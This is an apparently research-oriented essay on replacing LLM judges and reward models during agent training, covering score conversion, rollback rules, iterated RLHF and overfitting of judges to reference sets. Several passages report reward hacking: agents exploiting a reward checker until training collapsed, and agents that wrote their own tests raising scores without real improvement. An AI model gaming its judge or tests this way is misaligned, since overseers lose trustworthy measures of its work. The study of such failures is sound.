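Conversion does better with averages over large groups. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, had 12 models grade 977 Brazilian student essays on a scale of 0 to 1,000. The move from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 4.6 lowered the average by 133 points on the same essays. After a correction based on 100 essays with human scores, the false decline almost vanished, and the average was usually within 13 points of the right value. For single essays the benefit was much smaller. Across the models, the typical gap between a model's score and the human score fell only from 191 points to 160.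 (Some of the remaining gap may come from errors in the human scores.)

An agent's score is an average over many papers, which cancels out some of the judges' disagreements about individual papers but not those about something all the agent's papers share, such as style. Converting old scores is therefore reasonable for charting overall progress but risky for choosing between agents.

Old scores can still help decide what the new judge should grade first. Zhang and Yang simulated choosing the new judge's top 30% when it could grade only some of the proposals. For the Qwen pair, combining converted scores with 80 to 150 new grades gave a selection that closely matched the one from a full regrade. A training loop could use converted scores to order the queue while ranking agents only on new verdicts. It should also regrade a few variants at random, because the new judge might otherwise never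 grade a variant that the old judge undervalued.

### A record of the handoff

Even a loop that erases its old scores should have both judges grade a common sample of recent outputs from several agents, because that shows how much the standard has moved. In Sunkavalli's tests, regrading 20 essays was enough to detect four of the five version changes with at least 86% probability. Detecting the smallest change, 19 points, required about 100 essays.

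An invented record for a paper reviewer might look like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Judges | Reviewer 4 replaces reviewer 3. The record holds each one's model version, exact prompt, settings, tools and pass threshold. |
| Time | Evaluation 4,096 |
| Reference set | Version 2. The old reviewer is right on 84 of 100 papers and the new one on 90. They differ on 18, and the new one is right on 12 of these. |
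| Overlap sample | 60 recent papers, 20 from each of three writers. The old reviewer accepts 34 and the new one 22, including 19 that both accept. |
| Reason | Scheduled handoff, with a lead of six papers against a required five. The record names the person who approved it. |
| Scores | The loop archives 1,024 writer scores and removes them from the rankings. It keeps 2,048 results on real papers. |
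| Rollback | The conditions, the person who decides, and how long the old reviewer has to remain available |

The old reviewer accepted 57% of the 60 papers and the new one accepted 37% of the same papers, so the change of reviewer alone lowers the acceptance rate. This record should keep readers from mistaking the drop for a decline in the writers. Any chart of acceptance rates should show a break at the switch.

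The record has to include the prompt word for word. The newer Mistral model gave the same score to 90% of 48 proposals, but rewording the same instructions cut that share to between 50% and 73%. The rewording hardly changed the spread of the older model's scores.

### Rolling back

A rollback returns the previous judge to its slot when the new one proves faulty. Developers should write down the conditions before the new judge grades anything, when they can't yet know which agents it will favour. Reasonable conditions include:

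- The new judge does clearly worse than the old one on freshly labelled examples.
- Its provider changes the model.
- Developers find a mistake in the comparison that led to the promotion, such as wrong labels or a wrong prompt.
- People reject more of the work it accepts than an agreed share.

A fall in the agents' scores shouldn't be on the list, because a better judge may well be stricter.

Repeated checks can also trigger a rollback by chance. Li simulated judges that never changed and, following a common practice, ran an ordinary significance test at the 5% level after every new observation. The test raised a false alarm in 75% of the runs. Developers should either schedule the checks in advance and correct for how many there are, or use a test designed for continuous monitoring, like the betting test that Wu and colleagues offer for promotions.

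The rollback follows the same steps as any other replacement. The loop removes the scores that depended on the faulty judge and keeps the rest. It can also restore the earlier scores if it archived them and if the old judge and everything tied to its slot are exactly as they were. This fits the formal rule that a score is valid if it came from the judge now in use. The adversarial pool must also return to its earlier contents. Variants created in the meantime stay in the archive, and the old judge grades their stored outputs when the search returns to them.

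None of this works if the old judge is no longer available. During Sunkavalli's study, the provider cut off access to Claude Sonnet 4 after the model had graded the Brazilian essays but before it graded the English ones. Developers who depend on another company's model should check its retirement date before a handoff and name a backup judge. The backup's scores would need their own epoch.

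## Replacing a reward model between rounds of training

Selective erasure suits agents made of code and prompts around a fixed model, because the search can rank them again on new verdicts. When training changes the agent's weights, deleting old scores doesn't remove their effect, because they have already changed the weights. Undoing this completely requires restoring weights from before the old judge's first round, so developers should save the weights at every handoff.

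### The reward model and the penalty for moving away

A preference pair consists of two answers to the same prompt and a label for the one that a person preferred. The usual way of training a reward model on such pairs assumes that the chance of a person preferring answer $y_0$ to answer $y_1$ depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$P(y_0 \succ y_1 \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + \exp\big(R(x, y_1) - R(x, y_0)\big)}$$

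Here $x$ is the prompt and $R$ is the reward model's score. If two answers score 2 and 1, 73% of people should prefer the first. The same is true if they score 12 and 11, so the zero point is arbitrary and a 2 from one reward model can't be compared with a 2 from another.

The agent then trains to maximise the score minus a penalty:

$$r(x, y) = R(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y \mid x)}$$

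$\pi(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the agent gives answer $y$, and $\pi_{\text{start}}$ is the same probability for the starting model, normally one already trained to imitate good answers (the supervised model). If the agent has become ten times as likely as the starting model to give some answer, the logarithm is 2.3, and with $\beta = 0.1$ the penalty for that answer is 0.23 points. The average of the logarithm over the agent's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the agent has moved from the starting model. The penalty keeps the agent's answers close to the kind that the reward model learned from.

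Replacing the reward model can accidentally change the strength of this penalty. If the new model's scores are twice as spread out, the same $\beta$ restrains the agent half as much. *Forecasting How RLHF Responds to Reward-Model Edits Before Training* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also points out that under one common training method, the spread of the scores acts like a learning rate. The edited reward models in that study differed in spread by a factor of up to 1.56. Developers should put both models on a common scale before a switch. A 2025 survey, *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, recommends recording the scaling rules together with the reward model, since those rules are part of the reward.

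### One round, and the three choices between rounds

In iterated training from human feedback, each round, or epoch, has its own reward model. People compare pairs of the latest agent's answers, developers train a new reward model on these comparisons, and the agent trains against it, with the penalty, for a fixed number of steps.

The practice goes back to Stiennon and colleagues in 2020 and Bai and colleagues in 2022. *RLHF Deciphered* (2024) calls it effective but expensive and slow, because people have to compare new answers in every round.

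At each handoff, developers have to choose which preference data the new reward model trains on, whether to combine it with older reward models, and which weights the agent starts the next round from. Wolf and colleagues tested all three choices. Their agent was a language model with 410 million parameters, and their reward models had 70 million or 160 million. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for human labellers. In each of four rounds, it labelled pairs of answers to 1,000 instructions, and the agent trained for 6,000 steps. Every 300 steps, the large reward model also scored the agent on 2,000 instructions that the agent had never trained on. They ran all but one of the settings with eight random seeds. The setting that restarted the agent from the supervised model and used only the newest data and reward model had four.

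In the first round, the large model's scores rose, then collapsed and turned negative once the agent had moved more than about 200 units of KL from its start. By the fourth round, every method that restarted the agent avoided this collapse, regardless of how it chose data or combined reward models. The KL penalty can't have contributed much, because Wolf and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so even an agent 200 units away lost only 0.02 points on average.

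### Which preference data to use

The new reward model can train on the latest round's pairs, on all pairs so far, or on a sample from all rounds that is no larger than one round's data. Training on all pairs worked best. Its advantage was already visible in the second round and was clearest when the agent had moved 50 to 200 units from its start. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the latest pairs alone.

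These results are better evidence about the effect of the amount of training data than about the effect of its age. In the fourth round, the pooled reward model trained on 4,000 pairs, while the other two trained on 1,000 each. When the amount was equal, mixing in old pairs made little difference. Wolf and colleagues connect the result with earlier evidence that more data reduces overoptimisation. They didn't test 4,000 fresh pairs, which might have worked even better. But old pairs need no new labels, so pooling is the cheaper way to get a larger set.

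*Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025), whose method uses no new human labels, also found that mixing first-round and newer pairs worked better than using either kind alone. The newer pairs help the reward model keep up with changes in the agent, and the first-round pairs keep its scores stable.

Pooling has two weaknesses that would barely show in a four-round experiment. By the tenth round, only a tenth of the pool would come from the latest agent, so training might give too little weight to the kind of answers the reward model is about to grade. Old labels may also conflict with new ones if the developers have changed their instructions to labellers. In that case, it is better to relabel or drop the affected pairs than to train on both standards.

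### Whether to combine old and new reward models

Developers can keep every reward model instead of pooling data, then average the models' scores, take the lowest score, or average the models' weights to make a single model. With the small reward models, Wolf and colleagues found that averaging scores or weights was not clearly better than using the newest reward model alone and did not match pooling data. With the larger ones, averaging scores and taking the lowest score both came close to pooling data by the fourth round.

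Taking the lowest score makes sense if different reward models have different weak spots, because an agent then has to score well with all of them. But if the agent improves in a way that only the newest model rewards, an older model's low score will hold it back. Both methods also require running every old model on every answer, which averaging the weights avoids.

The size of a reward model may matter more than how reward models are combined. Larger ones did better throughout these experiments, and *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports the same at a much larger scale, where a reward model with 72 billion parameters handled unfamiliar answers from the agent better than smaller ones did. That project also used only training prompts from the reward model's data, because unfamiliar prompts often made training unstable or caused it to collapse.

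### Whether the agent restarts or continues

The third choice decides how much of the old judges' influence survives. In the first approach, the agent goes back to the supervised model at every handoff, as Bai and colleagues did according to Wolf and colleagues. In the second, it continues from its latest weights. The third is a compromise that starts the next round partway between the last round's starting weights and its final weights:

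$$\theta_k^{\text{start}} = (1-\eta)\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{start}} + \eta\,\theta_{k-1}^{\text{end}}$$

With $\eta = 1$ the agent simply continues. With $\eta = 0.5$ it keeps half of the last round's change.

Restarting the agents was the most robust approach. Agents that continued from their latest weights overoptimised again in the second round and did not recover, with average scores at or below zero in the third and fourth rounds. The comparison is fair because agents that restarted with the same kind of preference data improved in every round. The compromise between restarting and continuing improved steadily but did not catch up within four rounds, and the worst runs did not recover under it.

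Wolf and colleagues attribute the failure to a loss of variety in the agent's answers. This type of training compares different answers and strengthens the better ones, so it does little to improve an agent that always answers in much the same way. The next reward model probably suffers too, since pairs of nearly identical answers provide little information about what people prefer.

Restarting the agent each round discards most of its training. Four rounds take 24,000 steps, but the final agent is trained for only the last 6,000. The other 18,000 contribute only answers for people to compare. The final agent can also improve only as much as one round allows.

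*Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, by Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), provides evidence for continuing. After every 100,000 training samples, they retrain the reward model on the original preference pairs, giving more weight to pairs that the current agent would be likely to write. For a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected one $y_l$, the weight is

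$$w = \frac{\pi(y_w \mid x)\,\pi(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{start}}(y_w \mid x)\,\pi_{\text{start}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

In practice, the weights on the pairs are flattened heavily, because a few pairs would otherwise dominate. The agent continues from its latest parameters, and the penalty now measures distance from those parameters instead of from the supervised model. On a summarisation task, a large reward model scored the standard agent's summaries above the reference summaries 62.9% of the time. This rose to 71.4% with one retraining and 73.6% with two, averaged over three seeds.

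Most of that gain may come from letting the agent move further rather than from the new reward model. In a single-seed comparison, standard training reached 59.6%. Keeping the old reward model but moving the penalty's reference point raised this to 67.5%. The full method, with two retrainings, reached 71.7%, so moving the reference point alone gave about two thirds of the improvement.

The two experiments may be compatible. Ackermann and colleagues used a penalty of 0.05, nominally 500 times as strong (though the reward scales may differ), so their agents had probably exploited the judge less by each handoff. Continuing with the same agent seems to work unless it has already exploited its judge.

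Wang and colleagues took agents that had trained for 600 steps against a weak reward model, which had itself been trained on 3,000 pairs. The agents' rewards were already about 0.7 standard deviations higher than two stronger judges' scores justified. Some agents then continued under the weak model, and others switched to one of three better ones. After 200 steps, the best of these, trained on 80,000 pairs, had cut the excess by 0.38 and raised the stronger judges' scores by 0.27 compared with agents that did not switch. A much better reward model can therefore help an agent that has overoptimised, at least within a few hundred steps. But the agents that switched also used more formatting and wrote longer answers than those that didn't, so the old habits grew even as overall quality improved. No run restarted from the supervised model, so the experiment can't show whether a restart would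 have done better.

Developers can settle the question for their own agent by having people compare its latest answers with those from earlier in the round. If quality peaked and then fell, the next round should start from the weights at the peak or from the supervised model. Whichever weights they start from, changing the reward model also makes parts of the training setup out of date. Ackermann and colleagues reset the optimiser and the network that predicts future rewards. They found that retraining the reward model less often gave better results, and suspect that the prediction network is too inaccurate just after each reset. This is another reason to leave more time between handoffs, even when there are no scores to regrade.

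### How far the four-round experiment can be trusted

Wolf and colleagues found that by the fourth round the reward model's scores tracked the large model's much more closely, but most methods gained little after the third. Every method still showed some overoptimisation. The scores still diverged when the agent moved far from where it started, although the average scores partly hid this gap. Further rounds may therefore reduce overoptimisation only slowly, but four rounds are too few to establish a limit.

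The models are tiny by current standards, and some of the results depended on size. Combining reward models appeared to help at 160 million parameters but not at 70 million. The ranking of the methods might change again with reward models a thousand times larger. Agents that simply continued training might also fail less severely, because larger reward models are harder to exploit.

A more basic concern is that the large reward model standing in for humans both supplied the training labels and graded the final agents. If it overrates confident answers, the small reward models learn to do the same, the agents learn to give such answers, and the measured gap closes while real quality falls. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) acknowledges that its own stand-in's agreement with people on a fixed dataset doesn't show that it judges an agent's later answers reliably. Real labellers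 also get tired and disagree with each other. The experiment is therefore good evidence about how a small reward model can catch up with a large one, but weaker evidence about how well either tracks human judgment.

Each new reward model took over untested, so the results can't show how often a promotion test would have rejected one, or whether rejecting it would have helped. Such a test would not have been enough for the agents that failed to recover, because the fault was in their own weights. When training changes the agent's weights, a handoff requires a decision about the agent as well as the judge.

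### Practice at a large company

The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that companies with products in use rarely stop after one pass and keep updating their data and reward models. Some developers keep the same reward model instead. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a published training recipe, uses one ready-made open model throughout. Updating the reward model within a round, as in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026), raises the problems of a judge that changes at every step.

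The fullest account of repeated replacement comes from Meta. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of a model that plays user-created characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They retrain the reward model from the weights of Llama 3.1 70B, using all the preference data so far. They also train the chat model from Llama 3.1 70B, beginning with supervised training. Both choices match the most robust options in the small experiment.

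Even when training restarts from the original weights, the supervised data can carry over preferences from earlier reward models. Part of that data consists of answers that a reward model picked as the best of several, and the models that wrote those answers may have trained against earlier reward models.

Nie and colleagues also report how often four successive reward models agreed with people's choices in annotated conversations. Guessing would score 50%.

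| Trained on data up to | September batch | October batch | November batch | December batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | 72.5% | 57.2% | 55.8% | 57.5% |
| October 2024 | 71.5% | 72.1% | 55.7% | 55.5% |
| November 2024 | 73.2% | 74.3% | 72.5% | 61.9% |
| December 2024 | 74.2% | 73.5% | 75.4% | 74.2% |

Every reward model did well on the months it had trained on and much worse on later ones. The October model was far better than the September model on October's conversations, but no better on November's and slightly worse on December's. Comparing the two on October's pairs alone would have suggested a large improvement, when the new model had learned little that carried over to new conversations. The same figures support regular replacement, because a month-old reward model was right on only 56 to 62% of the new pairs. Adding new data did not make the models noticeably worse on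 old batches, which Nie and colleagues attribute to keeping the labelling instructions nearly constant.

Their work also shows that label noise can hide progress. In a separate experiment, training on pairs that three people agreed on raised a reward model's accuracy from 66.8% to 70.9% on other pairs with full agreement. Accuracy stayed at 59.0% on pairs with one randomly chosen label each, so a promotion test with a single label per pair could have missed the improvement.

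Meta's final check is a week-long test of the chat model, in which a random group of users gets the new version and the company compares their engagement with that of users who still have the old one. Seven of the eight versions tested after the public launch increased engagement. The exception was version 12. The reward model scored its answers above the previous version's in 70.7% of users' conversations, but in only 43.7% of internal ones. The week-long test then found almost no change in how many people used the product and a 2.9% fall in how much they used it. Meta now treats a reward-model win rate above 65% as a warning sign. The week-long test is hard to game through training, but it measures whether people keep chatting, not whether the answers are good for them.

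### Testing a new reward model before the agent trains on it

The simplest test compares the old and new reward models on preference pairs that neither was trained on. It shows which one agrees with people more often, but not how the agent will respond to the new one. A reward model could be right more often overall and still give higher rewards to long answers, which the agent would then learn to exploit during training.

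Wang and colleagues offer a way to predict the response from about 16 answers per prompt by the current agent. Developers score each answer with both reward models and check whether the difference between the scores goes together with some feature, such as length:

$$\Delta s \approx \kappa \; \mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Cov}_x(f, \Delta r)\big]$$

Here $f$ is the feature, $\Delta r$ is the new score minus the old one, and $\Delta s$ is the predicted change in the feature's average. The covariance is computed across answers to the same prompt, and $\kappa$, which is taken from earlier runs, reflects how far training will move the agent. Suppose the feature is length, four answers to a prompt have 100, 200, 300 and 400 words, and the new reward model changes their scores by −0.2, 0, +0.1 and +0.3. The covariance is 20, so the agent should start to write longer answers. If all four scores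 had risen by 0.3, the covariance would be zero and the agent would have no new incentive to change.

Wang and colleagues fixed their predictions before training. In runs with deliberately altered reward models, they correctly predicted the direction of all 20 changes for which the forecast was consistent across starting agents, and explained 82% of the size of the response in formatting and length. For the three real replacements described above, they correctly predicted the direction of all seven changes with consistent forecasts, and explained 66% of the size of the response. All these results come from one family of agents with 1.7 billion parameters.

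The forecast was less reliable for overall quality. It ranked the altered reward models by their early effect on excess reward almost perfectly, with a rank correlation of 0.94 after 20 to 30 steps, but by step 200 the correlation was −0.77. A short trial run would also have failed to predict the later ranking, because the actual ranking reversed between steps 25 and 200. The ranking of the three real replacements did not reverse, perhaps because none of them sharply reduced the reward for a feature that the agent already used heavily.

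That reversal is a reason for caution about a more direct test, which trains the agent briefly under each candidate. *LLM-ALSO* (2026) uses this test on groups of agents that learn to act together. At fixed checkpoints, a language model proposes changes to the reward. Starting from the same weights, the system trains one copy of the agents under each proposal and another with no change. A fixed rule adopts a proposal only if its copy does better on the real task and the gain is stable. Training then continues from the winning copy's weights, so one test determines both the reward and the starting weights at the handoff. The method requires a real measure of success, which a chat model lacks unless people compare its answers.

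*Jev-as-a-Reward*, by Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026), calls for offline tests and new training runs whenever a safety judge is updated to a new version. Switching to a different judge also requires a new confidence threshold and a human audit. In the offline tests, rescoring 4,324 labelled items with a new version cost $0.14, and the two versions agreed on at least 98% of the items in each dataset.

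Their training runs show why the cheap part isn't enough. The judge returns the probability that an answer is harmful. When this probability served as the reward, the amount of harmful output that the judge confidently passed fell in all 11 runs, according to a separate safety model. When the same judge's probability became a simple yes-or-no reward, the amount rose in both runs. The judge's accuracy on labelled examples was identical in the two cases, so no offline comparison of judges could have predicted the difference. (Lee, Moon and colleagues drew most of their pass criteria from these same results, so the criteria still need a test on new ones.)

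Developers could combine these ideas in a four-branch trial that pairs each reward model, old and new, with one agent that restarts and one that continues. People would compare the answers without knowing which branch wrote them. Detecting a preference of 55% to 45% takes about 780 comparisons for each pair of branches, nearly as many labels as a whole round of the small experiment. The forecast takes far less work, so it makes sense to use it first to reject reward models that would clearly push the agent the wrong way, and then to run the branches long enough to expose a late reversal.

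## Overfitting the judge to the reference set

A reference set gives a fair comparison only while the judges have developed independently of its labels, and each use of the set to choose a judge weakens that independence. Suppose the meta-agent that edits the judges never sees the 100 promotion examples. The first comparison on them is fair, but it selects the judge that did better on those examples, and later challengers are edited copies of judges selected this way. The copies inherit any quirks that happened to suit the examples. After several handoffs, the judges partly reflect the labels, although nobody trained the judges on them.

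In a main run of the RQGM, only 11 handoffs can change a judge. But the labels on the promotion examples influence nearly every new variant, because the search also uses results on those examples to decide which variants to copy.

### How far luck can raise a score

The RQGM's archive on DeepSWE ended with 82 variants. Suppose 82 judges toss a coin for every verdict on 100 balanced examples. A single judge scores 50% on average, with a standard deviation of 5 points. The highest of 82 independent scores is, on average, about 2.44 standard deviations above the mean:

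$$50\% + 2.44 \times 5\% \approx 62\%$$

On new examples the winner would fall back to 50%. The effect is smaller for real judges, because they don't guess and they share many mistakes. But if 82 equally good judges differ from one another on about 16 of the 100 examples, the winner's score will still be about 7 points higher than its true accuracy.

Developers can correct for this kind of luck if they choose all the judges in advance, because they know how many competed. The usual correction fails when each judge depends on earlier results. Suppose a judge starts with 100 random verdicts, and each challenger is a copy with one verdict reversed, on an example picked at random. The loop keeps the copy only if it scores higher. After 82 challengers the expected score is

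$$100 - 50 \times 0.99^{82} \approx 78\%$$

After about 450 challengers, the judge scores 100% on the reference set but is still right only half the time on new examples. This is an extreme case, because real edits change many verdicts at once and the RQGM promotes judges far less often. It shows why 82 dependent attempts can do more damage than 82 independent ones.

Overfitting can occur without a chain of promotions. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack on the public rankings of machine-learning competitions. The attacker submits random lists of answers, keeps those that score at least 50%, and takes a majority vote among them for each answer. With 100 examples and 400 random lists, the vote would score about 86%, while the best single list would score about 65%.

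Larger reference sets help, but they can still be overfit. Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, generated 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 random attributes and a random label. They kept the attributes that correlated with the labels in the same direction in both sets, then predicted each label by a vote of the 500 strongest. The resulting classifier scored over 63% on the holdout, although no classifier's true accuracy could exceed 50%.

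### The reusable holdout

Dwork and colleagues propose a procedure called Thresholdout, which limits what each question reveals about the holdout. At a handoff, the examples for edits would serve as the training data and the promotion examples as the holdout. The procedure works like this:

1. Calculate the judge's score on both sets.
2. If the scores differ by less than a threshold plus some random noise, report only the score on the examples for edits.
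3. If they differ by more, report the promotion score with fresh noise added, and take one from a fixed budget.
4. Stop answering when the budget is gone.

With a threshold of about 5 points, a challenger that scores 91% on the examples for edits and 89% on the promotion examples gets a reported score of 91%. This reveals only that the two scores are close. A challenger that scores 96% and 84% gets a reported score near 84%, which uses up part of the budget. The noise makes it hard to work out individual labels by changing one verdict at a time and checking whether the gap crosses the threshold.

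The guarantee holds no matter how the questions depend on earlier answers. With a large enough holdout, every answer is likely to be close to the judge's true accuracy until the budget runs out. The number of questions can grow exponentially with the size of the holdout, provided that the number of questions that expose overfitting grows more slowly than the square of that size.

The formal version requires far more examples than a typical reference set contains. It needs about 5.4 million to answer 82 questions to within 5 points of the truth with 95% confidence and a budget of one. Dwork and colleagues say the settings in their proof aren't meant for direct use. In their experiment, looser settings prevented the overfitting with 10,000 holdout examples.

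Even the looser version would work poorly with 100 examples. If a judge has a true accuracy of 88%, its scores on two separate sets of 100 differ by more than 5 points about a quarter of the time, so chance alone would soon use up the budget. The procedure also can't reliably rank two judges that are 4 points apart when its estimates may be off by that much.

A simpler method from the same paper, SparseValidate, answers only yes or no. The question at a handoff could be whether the challenger has passed a paired test against the incumbent. Suppose the loop may ask 82 such questions and get at most three positive answers. There are then at most 91,964 possible histories of answers, and each could lead to a different challenger. To keep the chance of wrongly passing the last challenger below 5%, each test needs an error rate of

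$$\frac{0.05}{91{,}964} \approx 0.0000005$$

A challenger would have to win at least 21 disagreements without losing any. If developers had fixed all 82 challengers in advance, 11 wins without a loss would be enough. Reusing the same examples raises the threshold, which is why the tests by Wu and colleagues described earlier require new evidence at each attempt.

### The Ladder

The Ladder needs no training score. It compares each new submission's score with the best so far. If the new score is higher by a set margin, the Ladder reports it, rounded to the nearest multiple of the margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so an attacker learns almost nothing from the many submissions that fall short.

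Blum and Hardt prove that the error in the reported record grows at most in line with

$$\left(\frac{\log(kn)}{n}\right)^{1/3}$$

where $k$ is the number of submissions and $n$ the number of examples. An ordinary leaderboard can have an error that grows in line with $\sqrt{k/n}$. The guarantee covers the best score so far and does not give an accurate score for every submission.

Its constants are also too large for a set of 100 examples. Even with the most favourable margin, the bound requires about 34,000 examples to keep the record within 10 points of the truth after 82 submissions, with 95% confidence. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds that when people have several accounts, the number of examples needed grows in proportion to the number of accounts. If each branch of a search kept its own record, it would act like another account.

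A practical version of the Ladder sets the margin from the data. The new score has to beat the record by more than

$$\frac{s}{\sqrt{n}}$$

where $s$ is the standard deviation of the example-by-example differences between the two judges. In the earlier case, the challenger won on 10 examples and lost on 6. Here $s$ is 0.4 and the margin is 4 points, so its 4-point lead just misses. It would need a lead of five examples, which is also the minimum lead used in the earlier table.

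Blum and Hardt describe this test as a heuristic, because the submissions depend on earlier results and the test doesn't correct for repeated use. With it, the Ladder's error under their attack on 4,000 labels still stayed within the range expected by chance from that many random submissions, while the ordinary leaderboard became heavily biased. On 1,785 real submissions to a photo-quality competition, however, the two leaderboards produced nearly the same ranking, and the ordinary one showed little overfitting. Participants who use a leaderboard only to check whether they have clearly beaten their previous best are already following the Ladder's rule.

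An RQGM handoff resembles a Ladder with no margin, since a challenger replaces the incumbent only when it beats it. But when the search chooses which variants to copy, it also uses results from judges that never win. To gain the Ladder's protection, developers would have to guide the search with one set of labels and decide promotions with another.

### What the RQGM protects against

The RQGM hides promotion results from its meta-agent, so the meta-agent can't write a rule for a particular promotion example. It also can't change the scoring code. *Self-Authored Verification Is Unreliable in Heuristic Self-Improving Agents* shows the danger of allowing such changes. In its 2026 experiments, agents that wrote their own tests could raise their scores without getting better at the real task.

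Hiding the results reduces overfitting but doesn't remove it. *VideoHarness-SRSI* (2026) measured this with programs that edited the code and prompts around a video-understanding model. When the editing program couldn't see the text of the validation questions, the resulting systems scored on average 2.0 points higher on validation than on held-out questions. The gap was 2.9 points for editing programs that saw records of earlier attempts and 3.2 for those that received multimodal feedback. Hand-written systems showed no gap, so easier validation questions are unlikely to be the cause.

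As the feedback became richer, the share of a validation lead that carried over to held-out questions also fell, from 0.54 to 0.30. At those rates, a 4-point validation lead would shrink to about 2.2 or 1.2 points on held-out questions. These systems answered questions instead of judging other systems' work, so the figures for judges may differ.

The doubling schedule gives the RQGM some further protection. Choosing one judge from an archive of $N^{0.6}$ variants reveals at most $0.6 \log_2 N$ bits of information about the promotion examples. If these examples affected only the handoffs, the 11 handoffs that matter would reveal up to about 53 bits in total, compared with up to about 890 for a handoff every 100 evaluations. By the counting argument that Dwork and colleagues use, ruling out a 5-point overestimate with 95% confidence would still take about 8,000 examples at 53 bits. Using the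 same examples to choose parents reveals more information about them.

The search never uses the test examples, which are the RQGM's audit set, so they give a fairer estimate than the promotion scores. In the paper-writing ablation, the runs that replaced their reviewers ended with reference scores between 91% and 95%, compared with 78.2% for the run that didn't. Some of that difference may be luck, because the replacement runs chose reviewers for high scores on the same reference examples.

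### What "monotone improvement" means

Iacob and colleagues base the guarantee of improvement described earlier on the number of right answers. Each replacement adds at least one right answer, so $N$ equally weighted examples allow at most $N$ replacements. A judge that starts with 84 right out of 100 can be replaced at most 16 times.

The proof covers only the examples in the set, so the coin-tossing judge with the reversed verdicts satisfies it. That judge's score on the promotion examples rises about 50 times in a row until it gets them all right, but its real accuracy does not improve.

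A promise about new examples needs a further condition. Suppose each judge's promotion score is within $\gamma$ of its true accuracy $A$. Then

$$A_{\text{new}} \ge A_{\text{old}} + \frac{1}{N} - 2\gamma$$

If $\gamma$ is 7 points and a challenger wins by one example out of 100, its true accuracy could still be 13 points lower than the incumbent's. Reusing the examples increases $\gamma$, so the condition becomes harder to meet as the run goes on.

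The guarantee is even weaker when the RQGM uses an adversarial pool. The judge's score is then half its accuracy on good reference examples, plus a quarter of its accuracy on bad ones and a quarter of its rejection rate on the pool. A new judge can therefore replace the current one despite being less accurate on the reference examples. The pool also changes after each replacement, which could move a judge's score by up to 25 points even if none of its verdicts on the reference examples changed. The limit of $N$ replacements no longer applies because the test isn't fixed.

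### Warning signs

The clearest sign of overfitting is a growing gap between promotion and audit scores. *FML-bench* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, measures a similar gap by subtracting the improvement on test data from the improvement on validation data. It treats a positive gap as a sign of overfitting and a negative one as a sign that the test data are harder.

A positive gap can also mean that the promotion examples are easier, so developers should compare it with the gap for the initial judge, which was not selected using those examples. Suppose the initial judge scored 74% on promotion examples and 71% on audit examples, and the current one scores 91% and 80%. The gap has grown from 3 points to 11. With 100 examples in each set, the second gap has a standard error of about 5 points, so a single measurement is weak evidence of overfitting. A steady rise over several handoffs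 would be stronger evidence.

If developers stop or change a run because of an audit result, they have used the audit set to make a decision, so they need one audit set for monitoring the gap during the run and another for the final estimate. The second set should also differ from the promotion examples in ways that new work might. *VERSE* (2026), which tests self-improving coding systems, has one test set of Python tasks like those used in the search and another of newer tasks in five languages, with only 20 of those tasks in Python.

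Repeated selection doesn't always produce a gap between validation and test performance. In *Simple Meta-Learning for HPO and CASH Using Performance Representations* (2026), the two improved almost together during automatic searches for good model settings. For one of the two kinds of search, both stopped improving at the same time, which the paper attributes to the limited range of settings available. Rewriting a judge's prompt and code allows far more possibilities, so this result is only mildly reassuring here.

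Gains concentrated in a narrow group of examples are another sign of overfitting. If a new judge outperforms the old one on ten examples and seven are proofs of the same problem, it may have gained little more than a rule for that problem. Developers can check the judge's instructions for such rules. In *VideoHarness-SRSI*, editors that could see the validation questions quoted them in their code 1.55 times as often as chance would predict in one setting and 1.27 times as often in another.

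Rewording the promotion examples is another check, because a sound judge should give the same verdict when the meaning hasn't changed. *reWordBench* (2025) made such changes to the inputs of leading reward models, and their accuracy fell substantially, sometimes to worse than guessing. Part of the drop may reflect overfitting to the original benchmark, though a judge can be sensitive to wording without having fitted any particular set.

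### Fresh labels and fewer comparisons

The most reliable response is to collect new labels from new sources and compare the finalists on them. The old promotion examples can then be used for edits, where the meta-agent can see them without harm.

Confirming an improvement takes the most new labels late in a run, when the remaining improvements are small. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (2026) analyses a validation method in which the number of evaluations needed grows with the inverse square of the remaining room for improvement. If a judge's error rate falls from 20% to 5%, confirming another improvement could take about 16 times as many evaluations. Developers planning a long run should therefore save much of their labelling budget for the later handoffs.

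A larger promotion set also leaves fewer evaluations for the search. *RoboPhD* (2026) examined GEPA, a system that evolves prompts on a fixed evaluation budget. With 200 validation examples, GEPA tried about 7 candidates. With 100, it tried about 13, and its test scores were higher in all eight paired comparisons. A smaller set can therefore help when there are few candidates, although it increases the risk of choosing one that scored well by luck. The RQGM compares far more candidates, so a larger set is likely to work better there.

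The shortlist described earlier also helps prevent overfitting to the promotion examples if developers choose the finalists on a separate steering set. Before the run, developers should limit how many finalists they will test on each promotion set, counting those that fail, and how many handoffs they will use it for. Once they reach a limit, the incumbent judge stays until new labels arrive.

### When a higher score doesn't make a better judge

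Testing a judge on fresh examples of the same kind can show whether it has overfitted a particular set, but not whether doing well on such examples makes it a reliable source of reward in training. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) describes a small model trained to check mathematics answers that did well on a fixed test. When this checker supplied the reward for another model, that model learned to exploit the checker and became less accurate, and training eventually collapsed. This instability did not occur with an untrained checker. The researchers detected the problem by having GPT-4o regrade answers to 1,000 training questions at each checkpoint.

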